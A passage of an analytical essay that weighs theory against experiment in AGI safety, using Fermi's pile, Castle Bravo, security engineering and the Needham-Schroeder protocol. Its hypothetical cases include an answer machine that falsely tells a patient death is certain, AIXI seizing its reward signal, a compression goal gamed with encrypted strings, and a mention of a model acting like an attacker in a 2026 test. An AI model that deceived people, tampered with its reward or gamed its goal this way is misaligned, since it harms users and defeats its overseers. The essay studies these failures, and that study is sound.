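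By Fermi's standard, Goertzel was proposing his experiments too early. He expected artificial toddlers to be well below any threshold, and he was probably right. But he had no equivalent of the leakage calculation to show it, and his plan did not include a quantity to monitor as the toddlers developed. In the draft of his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky contrasted engineers who can say what load a bridge will carry with alchemists who could not say how much gold a given amount of lead would make. He thought some early AI researchers had been closer to the alchemists. Fermi's team needed many experiments before they could make predictions like the engineers', so the contrast allows for experiments but favors starting with ones whose worst result people can calculate.

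### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* says the explosion was three times as powerful as expected. The designers knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would contribute to the reaction, but they thought the lithium-7 was inert. Instead, fast neutrons in the explosion broke up the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

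The designers had a detailed theory and some of the best physicists in the world, and they were still wrong about a main ingredient. A theory of AGI safety would have far less evidence behind it, so the builders can fairly ask why anyone should trust it without testing it on a real system.

The Institute can point out that this test revealed the mistake through an explosion three times as large as predicted, when people were already in danger. The first full hydrogen device, which the United States exploded in 1952, had not exposed the mistake because it contained no lithium. Firing fast neutrons at a small sample of lithium-7 in a laboratory might have revealed the problem safely, much as the cyclotron experiment had measured delayed neutrons without a chain reaction. Castle Bravo is therefore a better argument for testing the parts of a dangerous machine separately than for building the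 whole machine to see what happens.

The *Tale* admits that Fermi could have had a surprise of this kind. As the neutron level rose 16,000-fold, some unknown effect might have pushed *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could react. In that case, it says, part of Chicago might still be uninhabitable. It does not conclude that Fermi was wrong to go ahead, since as far as he knew he was in a race with Nazi Germany, and his experiment could not have wiped out humanity.

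The size of the possible loss matters more here than the quality of the theory. Castle Bravo's designers misjudged their fuel, but the bomb held a limited amount of it. This limited how far the explosion could exceed their prediction, and physicists survived to correct the theory. A builder who wants to correct theories of AGI the same way needs a comparable limit on what a prototype can do, and has to know that limit before switching the prototype on.

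## The comparison with security engineering

The Institute thought an AGI might be more like a thief than like the uranium in Fermi's pile. A thief looks for whatever a lock's designer missed, so the designer has to consider how someone might get around the lock. Fermi never had to consider how the pile might get around his precautions, because uranium behaves the same way whatever its operators intend. In 2013 the Institute borrowed from computer security the habit of looking for failures before they happen. It also took from fields such as aviation the principle that engineers should design for safety from the start.

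### The security mindset

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, explained the habit with SmartWater, a liquid containing a code unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove whose they are. Schneier thought of painting his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then calling the police. The liquid would work as its makers intended, but the police would arrest the wrong person.

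He wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He thought the security way of thinking was much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another drew a distinction that matters for AGI, between the unintended failures that engineers mostly study, such as those caused by floods or lightning, and the failures arranged by an intelligent opponent, which security people study. The same reader added that unintended failures are often far more likely, so in practice it may be better to listen to the engineer.

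In *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, a 2013 MIRI post, Muehlhauser complains that people who write about AGI safety often seem to ask how a solution will work when they should ask how it will fail. He illustrates this with a harmless-sounding proposal for a machine that would only answer questions in text. Given a goal, it would give the answer it predicted would lead people to achieve that goal.

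Viliam Bur, whom Muehlhauser credits with the example, imagined a patient asking a machine how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The machine replies that the patient will die soon whatever anyone does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It predicts that the patient will believe the report and commit suicide, which will get rid of the disease at no cost.

Some invented numbers show why the machine would choose this answer:

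| Answer | Predicted chance that the disease goes away | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the best treatment | 90% | $20,000 |
| Recommend a cheaper drug | 70% | $300 |
| Say, falsely, that death is certain and near | 100% | $0 |

The false report does better on both criteria because the proposal does not require the answer to be true or the patient to survive. Disconnecting the machine from the internet would not help, since the harm comes from the text its makers wanted it to produce.

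Bur found the flaw by thinking about the proposal, before anyone had built such a machine. A weak prototype might not have revealed it. If the machine was too bad at predicting people to predict how a patient would react to a hopeless prognosis, it would probably recommend treatments and pass its tests.

But Bur could find the flaw only because the proposal specified the machine's goal exactly. Nobody could have examined OpenCog in the same way, since its behaviour would depend on several interacting methods and on its upbringing. The example also doesn't show how widely a real machine would search for answers, which depends on its design. Muehlhauser himself warned that there was no sense in being infinitely sceptical of every result that might help.

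### Experts who break things

Security engineers judge expertise differently from the AGI builders. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky (2017) quoted Schneier's remark that anyone can invent a system that he himself cannot break. Schneier wanted people who vouched for a system to show what they had broken. By that standard, someone who has never built an AGI can earn credibility by finding flaws in other people's designs.

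The Arbital page gives two such flaws. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of its reward signal than by doing what its programmers wanted. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested at a Singularity Summit that a machine would do science and create art if its goal was to get better at compressing what it sensed. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would meet that goal better by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key. An encrypted string looks random, so the machine can't compress it until it has the key. It can then compress a million digits to a short description, and it could repeat this forever without doing any science.

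These discoveries weaken the complaint that theorists who had built nothing lacked grounds for their warnings. But they are easier to make than a security expert's, because Hutter and Schmidhuber had stated their goals precisely, and a flaw in a stated goal can be found on paper. Security experts often have to find flaws in finished systems whose designers have already looked for them.

### Designing for safety from the start

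In October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky, Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic), and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to autopilot software, whose programmers need guarantees about what it will not do. They therefore choose a very different architecture from programmers who only want to solve a problem with little effort. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which nobody who put safety first would choose.

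Yudkowsky agreed. He had never had much hope of making an AGI project's machine safe by bringing the project results thirty years later. Designers who began with a safe architecture could take less care with some of its parts. A component that searched for proofs could work in any way, provided that the rest of the system checked the proofs and the component could not break out. Components that chose actions or rewrote the system's code needed much more care. He thought people might reuse pieces of an unsafe AGI, but he did not expect that they could add a safe architecture on top of the whole.

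Amodei asked why safety had to begin at the lowest level. He doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it included a vision system that nobody fully understood, since the AI could learn the system's limitations. Yudkowsky was mostly happy to accept such a component. Steinhardt thought there was a tradeoff. The more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it to a project. Building it in from the start needed less technical work but much more effort to persuade developers. This is more plausible than a rule that safety can't be added later, and it allows for prototypes.

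Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (MIRI, August 2013) explains why engineers want systems they can inspect from the start. Testing a machine as a "black box", by looking only at its inputs and outputs, gives some confidence in it, but people have more ways to check it if they can also inspect how it works. Muehlhauser wrote that AI's most useful methods were unfortunately among the hardest to inspect. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers that mean little to an observer. Logic-based systems store their knowledge in sentences that people can read, but they had far fewer uses. He suggested investing disproportionately in methods that people could inspect, and in ways to make the others easier to understand.

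He admitted that this advice might not hold for large systems. A program with 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but he did not know whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. Even proofs about software, which work best on systems that people can inspect, rarely covered a whole system. Engineers on one project, often cited as a major success, had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the project.

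Developers have since taken the route Muehlhauser feared. The leading models are huge neural networks, and companies add much of the safety afterwards through further training, filters and monitoring. Lindsey's team is developing tools to read a model's internal activity, and the limits of those tools support Muehlhauser's view that such a system is hard to make safe afterwards. But those limits don't show that anyone could have built an equally capable system that was easy to inspect.

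The autopilot is also an awkward example for the Institute. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated one in 1914, long before anyone wrote autopilot software. Later engineers could design for safety from the start of a new project because they could study many working autopilots and the accidents that involved them.

Muehlhauser also compared Friendly AI to a Mars robot. Engineers test some of the robot's parts statistically, prove things about others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt objected that the engineers benefit from a simple environment: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence would need far more work.

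Yudkowsky explained why testing would be less useful for a superintelligence. If 1,000 independent trials all succeed, and all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/1,002. He trusted such a figure when the next trial was of the same kind. But a thousand successes in simulation do not give the same assurance about the first real-world attempt, and he expected superintelligence to change many conditions that nobody had been able to vary before.

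### What people learn from working systems

Security specialists have learned a great deal from existing systems. They normally test a working copy, so that a successful attack does little damage. They often expect someone who reports a flaw to supply a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works. A builder could fairly ask the Institute for a proof of concept too.

The Institute could answer that it is reasonable to ask for a demonstration from someone who claims to have found a particular flaw. It is less reasonable to ask for one from someone who only doubts that a new system has no flaws, especially if the only full demonstration would be a catastrophe. Small, harmless demonstrations would still be useful.

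The Pentium chip's division error is a good example of a flaw that people found through use. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was doing calculations with prime numbers when he noticed that the chip sometimes divided incorrectly. According to MIRI, the mistake cost Intel $500 million. It also became a standard example in arguments for proving that chips are correct. Using a real product showed engineers where they needed more theory.

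An imaginary case on the Arbital page shows how a working machine can leak something that a proof leaves out. A program compares each password it receives with the correct one, letter by letter, and stops at the first mistake. Its designer proves that it can reply only "Yep" or "Nope". But a guess with the right first letter takes very slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can work out the password one letter at a time. For a password of 20 lower-case letters, that takes at most

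26 × 20 = 520 guesses

instead of up to 26^20, or about 2 × 10^28. Even if the attacker has to repeat each guess a million times to measure the delay, the attack needs only 520 million attempts.

Yudkowsky used this example to criticise designers who are too confident in their proofs. It also supports the case for building, because the time a reply takes is much easier to notice on a running machine than in a proof about what the reply says. Someone who already knew about timing attacks could foresee the leak on paper, but security engineers know about them partly because earlier attackers timed real computers.

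A security tester's working copy of a web server has the same code as the original, so it has the same flaws. But a prototype AGI, such as an artificial toddler, is not a copy of the adult machine that people might later build, and the adult may have flaws that the toddler doesn't.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way for two people on a computer network to confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that person can read. *Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* sets out its three messages, in which *N*_A and *N*_B are random numbers that Alice and Bob choose:

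| Message | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to Bob | *N*_A and Alice's name | Bob |
| Bob to Alice | *N*_A and *N*_B | Alice |
| Alice to Bob | *N*_B | Bob |

The reasoning seems sound. Only Bob can read *N*_A in the first message, so when Alice gets it back she knows that Bob has replied. Only Alice can read *N*_B in the second message, so when Bob gets it back he concludes that he is talking to Alice.

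Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how an intruder could impersonate someone. Suppose that Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Mallory, a dishonest user of the same network:

1. Alice sends Mallory *N*_A and her name. Mallory encrypts them again for Bob and sends them on, so Bob thinks Alice wants to talk to him.
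2. Bob replies with *N*_A and *N*_B in a form that only Alice can read. Mallory can't read this message, but passes it on to Alice.
3. Alice recognises *N*_A and assumes that the reply came from Mallory. She therefore sends *N*_B to Mallory, who encrypts it for Bob.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. Without breaking any encryption, Mallory has got Alice to decrypt the one message that Mallory couldn't. To repair the protocol, Bob only has to include his name in his reply. Alice will expect Mallory's name, see Bob's, and stop.

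This flaw came to light through analysis rather than use. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* describes how Lowe found the attack with FDR, a program that checks the possible behaviour of a mathematical model, and then used it to check the repaired protocol. A University of Edinburgh lecture lists the original protocol among flawed protocols that people had put into use, so running a system for years does not necessarily reveal its flaws.

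This gives the Institute only limited support. Computer scientists had been able to read the three messages since 1978, and careful thought alone had not revealed the attack either. Lowe needed a computer to search through the possibilities. His search was a kind of experiment, though on a model rather than a working network. Meadows, in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, compared FDR with a tool the US Naval Research Laboratory had built for such problems. Both tools need an exact description of the system, and nobody in 2013 could have supplied one for an AGI.

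Lowe also solved a version of the problem that troubled the AGI builders. FDR could check the repaired protocol only on a small system, so he proved that if the small system was secure, a system of any size would be too. A similar proof for AGI would let people rely on lessons from a prototype, but neither the builders nor the Institute had one.

Lowe's analysis was itself incomplete. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) wrote that earlier proofs of the repaired protocol relied on simplified models of encryption that lacked a proper foundation. They proved the protocol secure when used with standard, provably secure encryption. Programmers still have to write the code correctly, and according to the Edinburgh lecture, many exploitable errors come from poor protocols and careless implementation, not from the encryption itself.

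### Whether an AGI is like an adversary

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the comparison with security is imperfect. Attackers exist whatever a security engineer does, but an AGI's designers have some influence over what it will want, and if they succeed, it will not be an adversary. He still thought the work was similar, because a machine that searches very hard for ways to satisfy its goal will find loopholes much as an attacker does.

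He described the difference from ordinary engineering in terms of logic. A bridge builder needs to find a design that stands up, while a security engineer needs to find one against which every possible attack fails. This is harder to achieve and harder to confirm, since a hundred failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail too. The makers of the text-answer machine would be in the same position, because even if they checked a thousand good answers, one terrible answer with a higher score would ruin the design.

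A commenter on the page separated two worries. One is that people give a machine a goal and regret it when the machine succeeds, as in the case of the patient. The other is that they train a machine to pursue one goal and it ends up with a different one. The commenter thought guarding against the first was sensible, but found the idea that training might produce a malicious superintelligence much more speculative and said the page had not defended it. The reply relied on the comparison with evolution, which shows that the second problem is possible, but not how often it will happen in machines.

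A machine can also act like an attacker without being hostile, as Mythos 5 did in the British test of July 2026.

The comparison is less helpful for finding remedies. Security engineers try to keep opponents out, whereas Yudkowsky thought people should never rely on outwitting a superintelligence. He wanted the main defence to be a machine that did not want to hurt anyone, and he said this had no strong equivalent in computer security.

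### Whether people could patch the failures

Software companies usually release a program and fix it after users complain. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted that this could be reasonable for a word processor, but not for a space probe or a nuclear reactor's control rods. If NASA's engineers found that a probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, he wrote, they would fix it even if they never expected that alignment to occur. Such a fault shows that the design is wrong and may be a sign of worse faults. The developers of OpenBSD, an unusually secure operating system, treat every crash as a security flaw for a similar reason. Yudkowsky and Soares still used the spacecraft comparison in the online supplement to their 2025 book.

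Security failures can't always be undone either. Companies used to send emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, until someone registered that name and began to receive the replies. Some contained bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could change the address, but they couldn't take back the information already sent. They still survived to learn from the mistake, as did everyone who had relied on the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

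Builders can correct a prototype in the same way while they can still stop it, as Goertzel's team did when OmegaCLAW damaged its own code. But a correction may only lead a machine to the next loophole. If the makers of the text-answer machine added a rule that the patient must be alive a year later, the machine might persuade the patient to commit a crime, because the prison would then pay for the treatment. Yudkowsky calls this kind of result the "nearest unblocked strategy".

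Security experience also counts against the Institute's own plan. Yudkowsky imagined asking a security professional to build an operating system that nobody could hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake. He thought the correct answer was "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." This is a good reason not to launch an unsafe AGI. But security engineers have working systems, precise mathematics and decades of practice, and they still issue patches all the time. Anyone without any of these advantages seems to have little reason to expect a Friendly AI to work the first time.

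### What the extra caution costs

Another comment on the Arbital page argued that advice to adopt a security mindset often amounts to a claim about tradeoffs. In ordinary security, people weigh extra work against the risk of an attack. The commenter thought AI was different because existing safety proposals could fail in more than one way. Some would make AI systems 100 times as expensive to run, or would work only if AI developed in an unlikely way. Others had subtle flaws that would trouble a security expert but might never matter. The commenter argued that working on these flaws left researchers less time to make a proposal usable.

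A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a safety method has a 60% chance of failing because nobody can afford to use it and, if they can, a 30% chance of failing because of a subtle flaw. Its chance of success is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. Researchers have time to halve only one of the risks:

| Chance of a subtle flaw | Success if they halve the cost risk | Success if they halve the flaw risk |
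|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 34% |
| 90% | 7% | 22% |

So the Institute's priorities make sense if subtle flaws are very likely to be fatal. The commenter thought the arguments for this relied mostly on predictions about AI progress, especially a fast takeoff, that seemed implausible.

The commenter preferred to start with less caution and adopt the security mindset once people understood which approaches might work, and guessed that this would have been the right order in early cryptography too. The Needham-Schroeder protocol fits that guess quite well, because it was a useful idea published with a serious flaw, which Lowe repaired. People working on AGI could follow the same order only if they became more cautious before they built the first machine that they could not stop and correct.
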